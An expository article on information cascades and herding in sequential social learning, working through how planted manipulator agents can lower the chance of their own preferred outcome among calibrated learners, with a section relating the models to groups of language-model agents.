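# When stubborn manipulators backfire in social learning among AI agents

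## What are herds, cascades and stubborn agents?

Social learning means learning from what others do or report as well as from one's own evidence. Economists and biologists have long studied it in people and animals, engineers have studied it in networks of sensors, and researchers now study it in groups of AI agents built on large language models. Watching other agents is useful because they often know something the observer does not. But the observer usually sees only their choices, not the evidence behind them, so a group can settle on a mistake that its members would have avoided by pooling what they knew. Someone can also try to steer the group by planting a few members that make the same choice every time, whatever the evidence, so that the others learn from those choices.

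The rest of the group sometimes follows the planted members. But planted members can also make their favoured choice less likely, because the others allow for the chance that any given choice came from a plant. Both outcomes depend on how agents interpret one another's actions, and the standard account of how they do this dates from 1992.

### The sequential model

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each also has a private hint, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's hint, which cancels her own, so she follows the slight initial lean towards A and goes there too. She would have chosen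 A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. Everyone ends up in A, although the hundred hints together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm the second person does to those behind her by making a choice that doesn't reveal her hint.

In the same year, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave the idea the form that most later work uses. An option is either good or bad, with equal chances, and agents decide in a fixed order whether to adopt or reject it. Each agent has one private signal, evidence that no other agent sees, which is right with probability p, between a half and one. Given the option's true quality, the signals are independent of one another. Each agent sees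 every earlier action but none of the earlier signals, and combines those actions with its own signal using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Agents gain nothing from conforming and copy one another only because each wants to be right.

The likelihood ratio summarises the evidence from the observed actions. It is the probability of those actions if the option is bad, divided by their probability if it is good. The ratio starts at 1, and a value below 1 favours the option. While agents still act on their own signals, each adoption reveals a good signal and multiplies the ratio by (1 − p)/p, and each rejection reveals a bad signal and multiplies it by p/(1 − p). One adoption and one rejection therefore cancel, so the ratio depends only on the lead, which is the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections.

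### A worked case

Let p be 0.7, and suppose an agent follows its own signal when the evidence balances exactly. Banerjee made the same assumption, as did Poojary and Berry (2020) in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*.

The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows it. Suppose it adopts. The second agent then adopts too if its signal is good. If its signal is bad, the two signals cancel and it rejects under the rule for ties. Either way, its action reveals its signal. If both agents adopt, the third can infer that both had good signals. A bad signal of its own would offset only one of them, so it adopts whatever its signal is.

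| Lead in adoptions | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the option is good, from the history alone | After adding a bad private signal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 30% | follows its signal |
| 1 | 0.43 | 70% | 50% | follows its signal |
| 2 | 0.18 | 84.5% | 70% | adopts either way |

The third agent's adoption carries no information, because that agent would have adopted with either signal. The fourth agent knows this, so it draws the same inference from the first two actions and also adopts, as does every agent after it. This is an information cascade, the state in which agents choose the same action whatever their private signals. A lead of two rejections starts a cascade of rejections in the same way. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026), which uses the same rule for ties, explains why a longer run adds no information. An agent that sees a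 lead of three or more recognises the later actions as copies and ignores them, which leaves a lead of two.

How often does the group get it wrong? Suppose the option is bad, and take the agents two at a time. Both signals are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a wrong cascade begins. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a correct one begins. In the remaining 0.42 of cases the two actions differ, the lead returns to zero, and the next pair starts afresh. If w is the chance of a wrong cascade, then w = 0.09 + 0.42w, which gives

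w = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155.

So the group adopts a bad option about 15.5 percent of the time and, by symmetry, rejects a good one equally often. Haddadan and Gao derive the general formula for this chance, (1 − p)² / ((1 − p)² + p²), by treating the lead as a gambler's winnings, which rise or fall by one until they reach plus or minus two.

An agent deciding alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so watching others helps, but much less than it could. If agents could see one another's signals, evidence would keep accumulating and the error would shrink towards zero. When they see only actions, a cascade usually begins within a few steps and learning stops. The chance that this has happened by the time ten agents have acted is about 98.7 percent.

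The 15.5 percent figure depends on how agents break ties. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, undecided agents toss a coin, which makes the second agent's action a less reliable guide to its signal. By their formula, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 24.7 percent for the same p. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking the tie rule each one uses.

A cascade lasts forever if nothing disturbs it, but it is based on little evidence. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call a cascade fragile if one public signal, no better than the one each agent already holds, can break it. In the worked case, a public bad signal cuts the lead from two to one, and the next agent goes back to following its own evidence. This happens whether three agents have adopted or a thousand.

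### Herds without cascades

A herd is a run of agents that all take the same action. It becomes a cascade once the agents' own signals no longer affect what they do. People often use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless for many purposes, but the difference matters when asking whether a uniform group is still learning. In the worked case, the first two adopters start a herd, but both used their own signals, so the cascade begins only with the third.

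Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning*, distinguishes herds from cascades by the public belief, the probability that an outsider would assign after seeing all the actions so far. This belief is frozen in a cascade but may still move in a herd, even though every agent takes the same action. It can move only if private signals are occasionally strong enough to overturn the crowd's choice. Each agent that conforms then shows that it did not hold such a signal, which adds slightly to the evidence for that choice. Smith and Sørensen proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) that cascades may never arise even where herds must, and that wrong herds are possible only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. The worked case has such a limit, since no signal moves the odds by more than a factor of 7 to 3.

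That result covers an option with two possible states, good and bad. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more possible states, whether a group learns can also depend on its members' initial beliefs.

Network researchers use "information cascade" differently, to mean the spread of a post or behaviour from one account to the next. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses it in that sense. A post can spread widely without anyone setting aside private evidence, so applying findings about one kind of cascade to the other requires further argument.

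### Stubborn agents and manipulators

The agents described so far are ordinary agents, which weigh their own evidence together with what they see others do. A stubborn agent takes the same action or makes the same statement whatever it observes. Several fields arrived at this idea separately and gave it different names. The engineers Poojary and Berry write of "fake" agents and point to three related kinds: the "crazy" agents of Smith and Sørensen, the "stubborn" agents in Acemoğlu and colleagues' work on how opinions fluctuate in social networks, and the "zealots" of the physicist Mobilia, who asked whether a single zealot could sway an infinite population of voters. Studies of how conventions change use the term "committed minorities". Haddadan and Gao use "stubborn" for nearly the opposite, an agent that always follows its own private signal. Such an agent helps break wrong cascades because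 it keeps giving the others new evidence, whereas a stubborn agent in the sense used here gives them none.

A stubborn agent need not have a motive. Krishnamurthy mentions both malfunctioning and malicious sensors in a network, and if a sensor always transmits the same reading, its neighbours cannot tell which kind it is. A stubborn agent also need not be an agent in the full sense. Poojary and Berry point out that their model works the same way if error or tampering causes some honest choices to be recorded as purchases, because later agents see only the record.

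A manipulator is a stubborn agent that someone has placed in a group to make the others adopt its action. The aim is to start a cascade, after which the ordinary agents keep choosing that action on their own. Krishnamurthy describes a case from 1995 in which two authors secretly bought 50,000 copies of their own book from shops whose sales fed the *New York Times* bestseller list. They expected the public to take high sales as a sign that informed readers thought the book was good. Krishnamurthy adds that the purchases would have had little effect if the public had known about them.

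In the worked case, two early adoptions are enough to start a cascade, so two manipulators at the head of the queue would always succeed against naive learners, who assume that there are no manipulators. Calibrated learners know the manipulator share ε, the probability that any given agent in the sequence is a manipulator. They cannot tell which agents are manipulators, but they give each adoption less weight because it might have come from one. They give rejections full weight because manipulators never reject.

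### Two kinds of backfire

Manipulators backfire when their presence lowers the chance of the outcome they want, relative to either of two baselines. Failure alone is not evidence of backfire, because a manipulator that changes nothing will usually fail too. In the worked case, a bad option loses 84.5 percent of the time without any interference.

Absolute backfire means that manipulators make their preferred outcome less likely than it would be without them. With p still at 0.7, a bad option wins 15.5 percent of the time among calibrated learners when there are no manipulators. When a very small share of agents are manipulators pushing that option, it wins only about 13.8 percent of the time, according to Poojary and Berry's formulas.

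With marginal backfire, adding more manipulators lowers the chance of their preferred outcome, though that chance may still be higher than it would be without any. In the same setting, the bad option has about a 36.5 percent chance of winning when the share of manipulators is just under 31.4 percent, and about a 21.5 percent chance when the share is just above that. The lower figure still exceeds the 15.5 percent chance without manipulators. Marginal backfire matters to an operator who already has agents in place, while absolute backfire matters to one who is deciding whether to interfere at all. For someone defending the group, only absolute backfire means that the manipulators have made the group safer.

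### How language-model agents learn from one another

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a file editor or a message board. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in most deployments they do not change while the agent works. Such agents learn from each other through their context, the text that the model has in front of it. If another agent's answer enters the context, the agent may revise its own, but once that text is gone, the model is the same as before.

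The learning can outlast a single conversation if the agent saves the text. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studies populations of agents that keep skill files, which are written procedures an agent reads when it solves a task. An agent can copy a peer's file, rewrite it and pass it on without any change to the model.

Some agents also share information without being asked. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of one model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to approximate. Each copy had eight test queries per function. The instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not ask anyone to use it. Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 messages per run, and its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect.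 Two OpenAI models each gained about 0.1, while three Anthropic models posted nothing.

The parts of the sequential model have rough counterparts among AI agents. The result of a query that only one agent has run is a private signal, and an answer on the message board is a visible action. But agents on a message board can post their raw observations as well as their conclusions. If the posts are honest, this brings the agents closer to the case where signals are visible and cascades need not form. An agent that copies a skill file in the experiments of Jha and colleagues also sees what reward the file earned, whereas agents in the sequential model never see the outcomes of others' choices. Finally, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that limited attention leads such agents to use only part of the information they receive, so a population pools less information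 than its connections suggest.

The largest gap concerns Bayes' rule, which an ordinary agent in the theory applies exactly, knowing that the others do too. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) brings language models close to this ideal by attaching a Bayesian calculation to each one, but the resulting agents can still herd on a wrong action. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that models without this calculation also herd, often more than people do. The backfire figures above depend on a separate question, whether these models also discount as calibrated learners would.

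## How can always taking the same action defeat the manipulator's own aim?

A planted agent that always adopts adds one more adoption to the record. But if the other agents know that some agents are planted, they have a reason to put less weight on every adoption they see, including the honest ones. Poojary and Berry found that which effect is larger changes several times as the share of manipulators grows, because agents reduce this weight gradually but can only choose to adopt or not.

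The setting is the sequential model, with an item that agents either buy or refuse. Manipulators always buy. Ordinary agents have private signals of quality p and are calibrated learners, so they know the manipulator share ε.

The backfiring depends heavily on learners knowing ε. Poojary and Berry, in *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades*, defend this assumption with studies suggesting that online shoppers learn, through experience and word of mouth, to expect some fake reviews. Readers in the 1995 bestseller case had no such warning, and when learners are naive, planted purchases can only help the manipulators. Subramanian, Le and Berry (2014), in *The Impact of Observation and Action Errors on Informational Cascades*, report that the book's authors secretly bought about 10,000 copies, well under Krishnamurthy's figure of 50,000, and that the book spent 15 weeks on the bestseller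 list and had sold about 250,000 copies by 2012.

### What a purchase is worth

As long as ordinary agents are still acting on their own signals, a purchase can come from an ordinary agent with a good signal or from a manipulator. The chance that the next agent buys is therefore

f_good = p + (1 − p)ε if the item is good,

f_bad = (1 − p) + pε if the item is bad.

A refusal can come only from an ordinary agent with a bad signal. The probability of a refusal is (1 − p)(1 − ε) for a good item and p(1 − ε) for a bad one. The factor 1 − ε cancels when an agent compares the two, so a refusal multiplies the odds that the item is bad by p/(1 − p), just as it would with no manipulators.

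A purchase shifts the odds by f_good/f_bad, which is smaller. Poojary and Berry measure how much smaller with a weight, η:

η = log(f_good / f_bad) / log(p / (1 − p)).

The logarithms let agents add quantities instead of multiplying odds. A refusal counts for 1 and a purchase for η. The value of η is 1 when there are no manipulators and falls towards 0 as ε approaches 1.

When p = 0.7 and 10 percent of agents are manipulators (ε), the next agent buys with probability 0.73 if the item is good and 0.37 if it is bad. A purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the item is good by about 1.97, while a refusal divides them by 2.33. That makes η about 0.80, so five purchases offset four refusals. When half the agents are manipulators, η is about 0.32, and one refusal offsets three purchases.

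Because manipulators buy at the same rate whether the item is good or bad, a purchase can never shift the odds by more than a factor of 1/ε, however well informed the ordinary agents are. Refusals have no such limit. Better private signals can therefore make a run of purchases weaker evidence relative to a signal that contradicts it. At ε = 30 percent, two purchases in a row at the start of the queue trigger a cascade when p is 0.7, but it takes three when p is 0.9.

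### A walk between two boundaries

An ordinary agent needs only one number from the history, which Poojary and Berry call h:

h = η × (number of purchases) − (number of refusals).

This is the lead from the case without manipulators, except that each purchase counts for less. On the same scale, an agent's own signal counts for 1 in either direction. If h is above 1, even an agent with a bad signal buys, and a cascade of purchases begins. If h is below −1, even an agent with a good signal refuses, and a cascade of refusals begins. If h is from −1 to 1, inclusive, the agent follows its own signal.

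So h is a random walk that starts at 0, rises by η with each purchase, falls by 1 with each refusal, and stops once it leaves the range from −1 to 1. The manipulators win if h rises above 1.

Raising ε makes the upward steps in this walk more frequent, because more of the agents are manipulators, but also shorter, because each purchase is weaker evidence. Downward steps become rarer but stay the same length.

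### Why slight suspicion is enough

One purchase and one refusal cancel exactly when there are no manipulators, but the refusal slightly outweighs the purchase when there are any.

Suppose p is 0.7 and ε is 1 percent, which makes η about 0.978. The first agent buys and the next two refuse. Without manipulators, the balance would go from 1 to 0 to −1, and the fourth agent would follow its own signal. With manipulators, it goes from 0.978 to −0.022 to −1.022, just past the boundary. A fourth agent with a good signal then puts the chance that the item is good at 49.5 percent instead of 50, so it refuses, and so does everyone after it.

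If the actions are reversed, with one refusal followed by two purchases, the balance goes from −1 to −0.022 to 0.956. That is still inside the boundary, so no cascade starts. After an even split, then, one more refusal starts a cascade of refusals, while a cascade of purchases takes two more purchases in a row.

How much the manipulators hurt their own aim can be calculated in the same way as the 15.5 percent for the case without them. Suppose the item is bad and ε is so small that manipulators hardly ever appear. The first two agents both buy with probability 0.09, which starts a purchase cascade. They both refuse with probability 0.49, which starts a refusal cascade. With the remaining probability of 0.42, one buys and the other refuses.

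Let u be the chance of a purchase cascade after a split. The next agent has to buy, which happens with probability 0.3. Then either the agent after that buys as well, with probability 0.3, and the cascade begins, or it refuses, with probability 0.7, and the split is back. So

u = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7u), which gives u = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 0.114.

The overall chance of a purchase cascade is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.114, or about 13.8 percent. Without manipulators, an even split would restart the contest, and the chance of a purchase cascade from there would be 15.5 percent instead of 11.4 percent. Even splits therefore account for the whole fall in the overall chance, from 15.5 to 13.8 percent.

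A good item suffers more. The same steps with 0.7 and 0.3 exchanged give a 62.0 percent chance after a split, where it would have been 84.5 percent, and an overall chance of about 75.1 percent. For any p, the limits as ε shrinks to zero are

bad item: (1 − p)² × [1 + p(1 − p)] / [1 − p(1 − p)],

good item: p² × [1 + p(1 − p)] / [1 − p(1 − p)].

Both chances are lower than they would be with no manipulators, for every p between a half and one. Poojary and Berry conclude that, whether the item is good or bad, some range of small manipulator shares always makes the manipulators' own preferred outcome less likely (absolute backfire).

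The strategy backfires because the other agents know that manipulators might be present. If one agent in a million is a manipulator, nearly every run reaches a cascade before any manipulator appears, so planted purchases have almost no effect. Yet the bad item wins only 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent without manipulators. As the manipulators' share ε grows, their purchases increasingly offset the effect of the suspicion. The bad item's chance rises to about 14.5 percent at ε = 1 percent and returns to 15.5 percent at about 2.3 percent, or one agent in 43. Above that share, manipulators make the bad item more likely to win than it would be without them.

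The break-even share depends heavily on how good the private signals are. By the same formulas, it is about 5.3 percent when p is 0.6 and about 0.1 percent when p is 0.9. For bad items, absolute backfire thus occurs mainly in groups whose members individually know little. Well-informed agents seldom split evenly over a bad item, so the manipulators can lose little from how splits resolve.

### Why the chance rises, then drops

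For larger shares, the cases can't be counted by hand. Purchases and refusals no longer cancel, so each mixture of the two leaves a different balance, and the balance can take infinitely many values. Poojary and Berry therefore divide every history that ends in a purchase cascade into stages.

At the start of stage n, let r_n be the number of purchases in a row that would begin a cascade from there, and let f be the chance that the next agent buys (f_good or f_bad, depending on the item). If those r_n purchases come without interruption, the cascade begins. If a single refusal falls somewhere before the last of them, the balance ends up between 0 and η, and the next stage starts. The refusal can fall in any of r_n places. A second refusal before the stage is over takes the balance below −1, and the item has lost. Writing P_n for the chance of a purchase cascade from the start of stage n,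 this gives

P_n = f^(r_n) × [1 + r_n × (1 − f) × P_(n+1)].

The answer is P_1. In the first stage, r_1 is one more than the whole part of 1/η. In later stages, r_n is the smallest whole number that takes the balance above 1, which is always either r_1 or r_1 − 1. The recursion never ends, but setting P to 1 at a later stage and working backwards gives an approximation of P_1. Each extra stage at least halves the largest possible error, so ten stages bring it below a tenth of a percentage point.

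The number of purchases needed explains the shape of the result. From a balance of zero, two purchases start a cascade as long as 2η is greater than 1. Once η has fallen to a half, two purchases only bring the balance to the boundary, and it takes a third to cross it. In general the requirement goes from r purchases to r + 1 when η falls to 1/r. With α standing for p/(1 − p), that happens when

(α + ε) / (1 + αε) = α^(1/r),

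and solving for ε gives the thresholds

ε_r = (α − α^(1/r)) / (α^(1 + 1/r) − 1).

The first of these is zero. For p = 0.7 the next four are about 31.4, 48.1, 58.3 and 65.1 percent.

Between two thresholds, the number of purchases needed to start a purchase cascade from zero stays the same, while f rises with ε because more manipulators mean more purchases. The chance of a purchase cascade therefore tends to go up. At a threshold, the required run becomes one purchase longer. Crossing the threshold takes only a tiny increase in manipulators, so f barely changes and the chance falls abruptly. Every sequence of actions that starts a purchase cascade just above the threshold also starts one just below it, but the reverse isn't true. For instance, two purchases at the head of the queue are enough just below 31.4 percent but not just above it.

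At the thresholds the recursion simplifies, because every stage after the first needs the same number of purchases. The chance just below ε_r is

f^r / [1 − r(1 − f)f^r],

and just above it is that figure multiplied by f × [1 + (1 − f)f^r]. For a bad item with p = 0.7, f is about 0.52 at the 31.4 percent threshold. The chance is 36.5 percent on the lower side and 21.5 percent on the upper, so a negligible addition of manipulators costs them about 41 percent of their chance of success. At 48.1 percent the fall is from 35.9 to 25.0. The drops get smaller at each later threshold and eventually vanish, since going from twenty purchases to twenty-one matters less than going from two to three.

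These falls are only marginal backfire, because once ε passes 2.3 percent, the bad item's chance stays above the 15.5 percent it would have without manipulators. An operator who has raised the share of manipulators past 31.4 percent would do better to remove some. The bad item's chance also never exceeds 36.5 percent, so among calibrated learners with signals of this quality, no share of manipulators makes a bad item more likely to win than to lose.

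Smaller drops occur between the main thresholds. At ε of about 18.5 percent, η falls to two thirds, and three purchases against one refusal no longer start a cascade. By the recursion, the bad item's chance falls from about 29.0 percent just before that point to 24.5 percent just after. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) calculates further thresholds of this kind, for histories with several refusals, and finds that these and the main thresholds account for most of the breaks in the curve.

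### Interference from both sides

Both kinds of backfire come from discounting, but they don't need the same conditions, as interference that affects both actions equally shows. Subramanian and colleagues studied a record with random errors, in which purchases and refusals are equally likely to appear as their opposite. Agents who know the error rate discount both actions equally, so one purchase and one refusal still cancel out.

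In that model, the chance of a wrong cascade doesn't change suddenly when errors first appear. With p = 0.7, it rises smoothly from 15.5 percent to 30 percent as the error rate goes from zero to about 23.9 percent. At that error rate, the lead needed for a cascade goes from two to three, and the chance of a wrong cascade drops to about 21.9 percent. Subramanian and colleagues note that, oddly, more noise improves the group's decisions over some range. So the drops at thresholds require only agents who discount the actions they observe and count them in whole numbers. The drop at zero depends on interference that favours one side, because such interference tips an even split.

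Han considers manipulators on both sides, a share ε that always buys and a share β that always refuses. Ordinary agents then discount both actions, but equally only if the two shares match. The thresholds for ε are multiplied by 1 − β, so if 10 percent of agents always refuse, the large drop moves from 31.4 percent to about 28.3 percent. For a bad item with p = 0.7, Han also finds that adding manipulators who refuse lowers the chance of a purchase cascade at most values of ε and makes the drops shallower.

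### When nearly everyone is a manipulator

As ε approaches 1, a purchase carries almost no information, and ordinary agents need a longer and longer run of purchases before they will ignore a bad signal. Very long runs are still common because nearly every agent is buying, so neither bad nor good items are certain to lose.

The two tendencies settle into a fixed ratio. Let t be the average number of refusals that turn up in a stretch long enough to start a purchase cascade. As the share of manipulators rises, refusals get rarer at the same rate as the stretch gets longer, so t approaches a constant:

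bad item: t = α log α / (α − 1),

good item: t = log α / (α − 1).

For p = 0.7 this is about 1.48 refusals for a bad item and 0.64 for a good one. Refusals this rare and scattered follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. It gives a chance of e^(−t) that the stretch contains none, in which case the cascade begins. It gives a chance of t × e^(−t) that the stretch contains exactly one, and then the agents are back where they started. Two or more refusals end the contest. If P is the chance of a purchase cascade, then P = e^(−t) + t × e^(−t) × P, and so

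P = 1 / (e^t − t),

which is Poojary and Berry's limit. It comes to 34.2 percent for a bad item and 79.8 percent for a good one.

A few honest refusals are therefore still quite informative among thousands of planted purchases, though how informative depends on the signals behind them. When p is below about 0.57, the formula gives a bad item a better than even chance, and that chance approaches 58 percent as the signals become uninformative.

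### Who gains and who loses

The table shows the results for p = 0.7. The last column gives the chance that the group settles on the wrong choice when good and bad items are equally common.

| Manipulator share | Purchases in a row needed at the start | Bad item wins | Good item wins | Group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Just above 0 | 2 | 13.8% | 75.1% | 19.4% |
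| Just below 31.4% | 2 | 36.5% | 85.2% | 25.7% |
| Just above 31.4% | 3 | 21.5% | 76.5% | 22.5% |
| Just below 48.1% | 3 | 35.9% | 83.7% | 26.1% |
| Just above 48.1% | 4 | 25.0% | 77.3% | 23.8% |
| Approaching 100% | no limit | 34.2% | 79.8% | 27.2% |

When the item is bad, the ordinary agents gain whatever the manipulators lose. If the manipulators' share is below 2.3 percent, they do worse than if they had stayed away, and the ordinary agents do better. Above that share, the manipulators gain and the ordinary agents lose. Each time the share crosses a threshold, the ordinary agents recover part of their loss, but they remain worse off than if nobody had interfered.

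When the item is good, manipulators and ordinary agents both want it to win, and both lose when it doesn't. Slight suspicion lowers a good item's chance of winning by 9.4 percentage points, but a bad item's by only 1.7. So when manipulators are a tiny share of the group, the group does worse overall, even though it is harder to fool with a bad item. Average error is the fairer measure of how ordinary agents fare, because they usually can't tell which kind of item they face. It rises from 15.5 to 19.4 percent.

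The extra mistakes come from deciding too early. Without manipulators, a group that has split evenly needs at least two more actions before a cascade can start, but if agents are even slightly suspicious, one more refusal is enough. When the item is good, 12.6 percent of all runs enter a cascade of refusals this way after three agents, with one good signal and two bad ones. In an unsuspecting group, later agents would have kept revealing their signals and would often have corrected the mistake.

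Poojary and Berry measure the loss in payoffs, where buying a good item earns half a unit, buying a bad one loses half a unit, and refusing earns nothing. For p = 0.7, even a tiny share of manipulators lowers an ordinary agent's long-run payoff by about 11 percent. The loss approaches one sixth as private signals become worthless and zero as they become perfect.

Crossing a threshold, by contrast, helps ordinary agents on average. At the 31.4 percent threshold, the good item's chance falls by 8.7 points, but the bad item's falls by 15.1, so the group's error drops from 25.7 to 22.5 percent. Poojary and Berry prove that the average improves at every threshold above zero, for any signal quality. But they report in *Welfare effects of ex-ante bias and tie-breaking rules on Observational Learning* that at p = 0.7 ordinary agents are still worse off on average with any share of manipulators than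 with none, although a different rule for ties or a slight initial leaning towards buying can change that.

Even so, ordinary agents never do better by ignoring the record. A later agent expects to do at least as well as an earlier one, and even when manipulators take almost every action, the error is 27.2 percent, compared with 30 percent for an agent deciding alone. Poojary and Berry prove that this holds for every p, provided agents discount correctly.

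Planting agents to support a claim backfires most when the claim is true. At p = 0.7, manipulators lower a good item's chance of success at almost every share of the queue. The only exception in the recursion is a narrow band from about 29.8 to 31.4 percent manipulators, where the chance rises from its unaided level of 84.5 percent to at most 85.2 percent. A slightly larger share leaves it eight points below the unaided level.

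## Which assumptions does the reversal depend on?

The results above assume that ordinary agents know the manipulator share, start with no leaning, follow their own signals when the evidence balances, and receive only two kinds of signal. They also assume that all manipulators always push the same action. Marginal backfire requires agents who adjust their suspicion to the number of manipulators. Absolute backfire is more sensitive to the assumptions. It depends on how agents treat evenly balanced evidence, and a difference of two percentage points in the group's initial belief can determine whether it happens.

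### Learners who don't know the share

A naive learner counts every purchase in full, so a lead of two starts a cascade, just as it would without manipulators. Let q be the chance that the next agent buys, which for a bad item is (1 − p) + pε. The formula for a group without manipulators then applies with q in place of 1 − p, so the chance of a purchase cascade is

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

The odds of a purchase cascade are the square of q/(1 − q). Each added manipulator raises q and so makes a purchase cascade more likely. Neither kind of backfire occurs among naive learners.

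If p = 0.7 and 10 percent of agents are manipulators, the next agent buys a bad item with probability 0.37. The formula then puts the bad item's chance of winning at 0.1369 / (0.1369 + 0.3969), or about 25.6 percent. Calibrated learners see the same purchases but give each one 0.80 times the weight of a refusal. In Poojary and Berry's recursion, they need two purchases in a row in the first stage, one in each of the next three stages, and then two again, so the bad item wins about 22.0 percent of the time. Without manipulators it would win 15.5 percent of the time, so discounting removes a little over a third of what the manipulators gain from naive learners.

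The gap widens quickly as the share grows.

| Manipulator share | Bad item wins, naive learners | Bad item wins, calibrated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 22.0% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 27.5% |
| Approaching 100% | 100% | 34.2% |

Once the share passes two sevenths, or about 28.6 percent, naive learners become more likely than not to adopt a bad item, while calibrated learners with signals of this quality do not.

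The naive figures may even be too low, because the formula treats a refusal cascade as permanent. Manipulators keep buying during one, and a naive learner has no explanation for those purchases. If it dismisses them as mistakes, the formula holds. But if it takes each one as a sign that somebody had good news, the refusal cascade breaks and a purchase cascade can still form. Purchase cascades don't break this way, because manipulators never refuse, so in that case the bad item would eventually win at any share of manipulators above zero.

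Naive learners still make fewer mistakes as a group when manipulators are scarce. When the share of manipulators is 10 percent, a good item wins about 88.0 percent of the time among naive learners and 79.4 percent among calibrated ones. If good and bad items are equally common, the naive group is wrong 18.8 percent of the time and the calibrated group 21.3 percent. By the same formulas, the naive group does better until the share reaches about 18.5 percent. Each calibrated agent makes the best choice it can from the record it sees, but below that share the calibrated group makes more mistakes because it decides too early.

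Agents that suspect manipulation but assume the wrong share of manipulators fall between these two kinds of learner. Suppose they always assume a share of 10 percent. A bad item then wins about 13.8 percent of the time if there are no manipulators, 22.0 percent if the share really is 10 percent, and 31.9 percent if it is 20 percent. The chance keeps rising with the share because the record fills with purchases while the learners' rule for reading it stays the same. Under a fixed rule, turning a refusal into a purchase moves the balance up and can never help a refusal cascade. So a constant level of suspicion, however high, doesn't produce the drops at the thresholds, which require the assumed share to change with the actual one.

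Economists study these errors under the name misspecified learning, in which agents reason correctly from a wrong model of their situation. Bohren and Hauser (2017), in *Bounded Rationality And Learning*, prove that agents whose models are approximately correct almost surely learn the truth in the long run. Bohren and Hauser (2018), in *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, give a criterion for working out what larger errors lead to. Learners who greatly overestimate how much new information each action carries can become certain of something false, and those who overestimate how much others are copying may never settle on a belief. Naive learners make the first mistake because they treat planted purchases as new information.

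The result for small errors offers little reassurance here because it concerns what happens as information keeps accumulating, and Bohren and Hauser's agents learn from public signals as well as one another's actions. In the sequential model with two-valued signals, even perfectly calibrated learners stop learning within a few steps, and a trace of suspicion can greatly change where they stop.

### Ties and first impressions

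Absolute backfire at small shares comes from even splits, so its size depends on what agents would have done with balanced evidence anyway. Poojary and Berry compare agents who break ties by following their own signals with agents who break them by following the crowd. They also compare groups that start indifferent with groups that lean slightly towards one action.

Under the follow-the-crowd rule with no manipulators, the second agent copies the first even if its own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after it. The group is therefore as accurate as its first member. If agents slightly suspect that a buyer could be a manipulator, one purchase no longer quite offsets a bad signal, so the second agent follows its own signal. A refusal still counts in full, so one by the first agent still starts a cascade. With p = 0.7, the chance that the group settles on buying a bad item falls from 30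 to 11.4 percent.

A slight leaning towards buying works similarly. Without manipulators, it lets a single purchase start a cascade, and a bad item wins 38.0 percent of the time. Once the manipulator share is large enough to outweigh the leaning, starting a cascade takes two purchases, and a bad item wins 13.8 percent of the time.

The table gives results for p = 0.7. Each cell shows the chance without manipulators, then the chance with a very small share of them. For a group that leans towards buying, that share must be just large enough to outweigh the leaning. The coin-toss row comes from applying the same reasoning to the rule in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's original model.

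| Tie rule or initial leaning | Bad item wins | Good item wins | Group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal breaks ties | 15.5% → 13.8% | 84.5% → 75.1% | 15.5% → 19.4% |
| Coin toss breaks ties | 24.7% → 12.6% | 75.3% → 68.5% | 24.7% → 22.0% |
| Crowd breaks ties | 30.0% → 11.4% | 70.0% → 62.0% | 30.0% → 24.7% |
| Slight leaning towards buying | 38.0% → 13.8% | 88.6% → 75.1% | 24.7% → 19.4% |
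| Slight leaning against buying | 11.4% → 11.4% | 62.0% → 62.0% | 24.7% → 24.7% |

The loss to ordinary agents described earlier occurs only in the first row. With a coin toss, the follow-the-crowd rule or a leaning towards buying, a few manipulators make the group more accurate on average. For the follow-the-crowd rule, Poojary and Berry prove the stronger result that no share of manipulators, however large, lowers any ordinary agent's expected payoff. They note that this is odd, because worse information can never help a single decision-maker.

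One of their examples corresponds to a group that starts out 51 percent confident that the item is good, the same slight lean as in Banerjee's story of the two restaurants. By their recursion, a bad item's chance falls from 34.8 to 15.4 percent as the manipulator share passes about 2.2 percent. At every share above 1 percent, it stays below the 38.0 percent it would be without manipulators. If the group starts at 49 percent instead, a bad item's chance is 11.4 percent without manipulators. The first few manipulators raise it, and it never falls below that level at any share. In these two cases, manipulators backfire only when the group already leans toward thinking the item is good.

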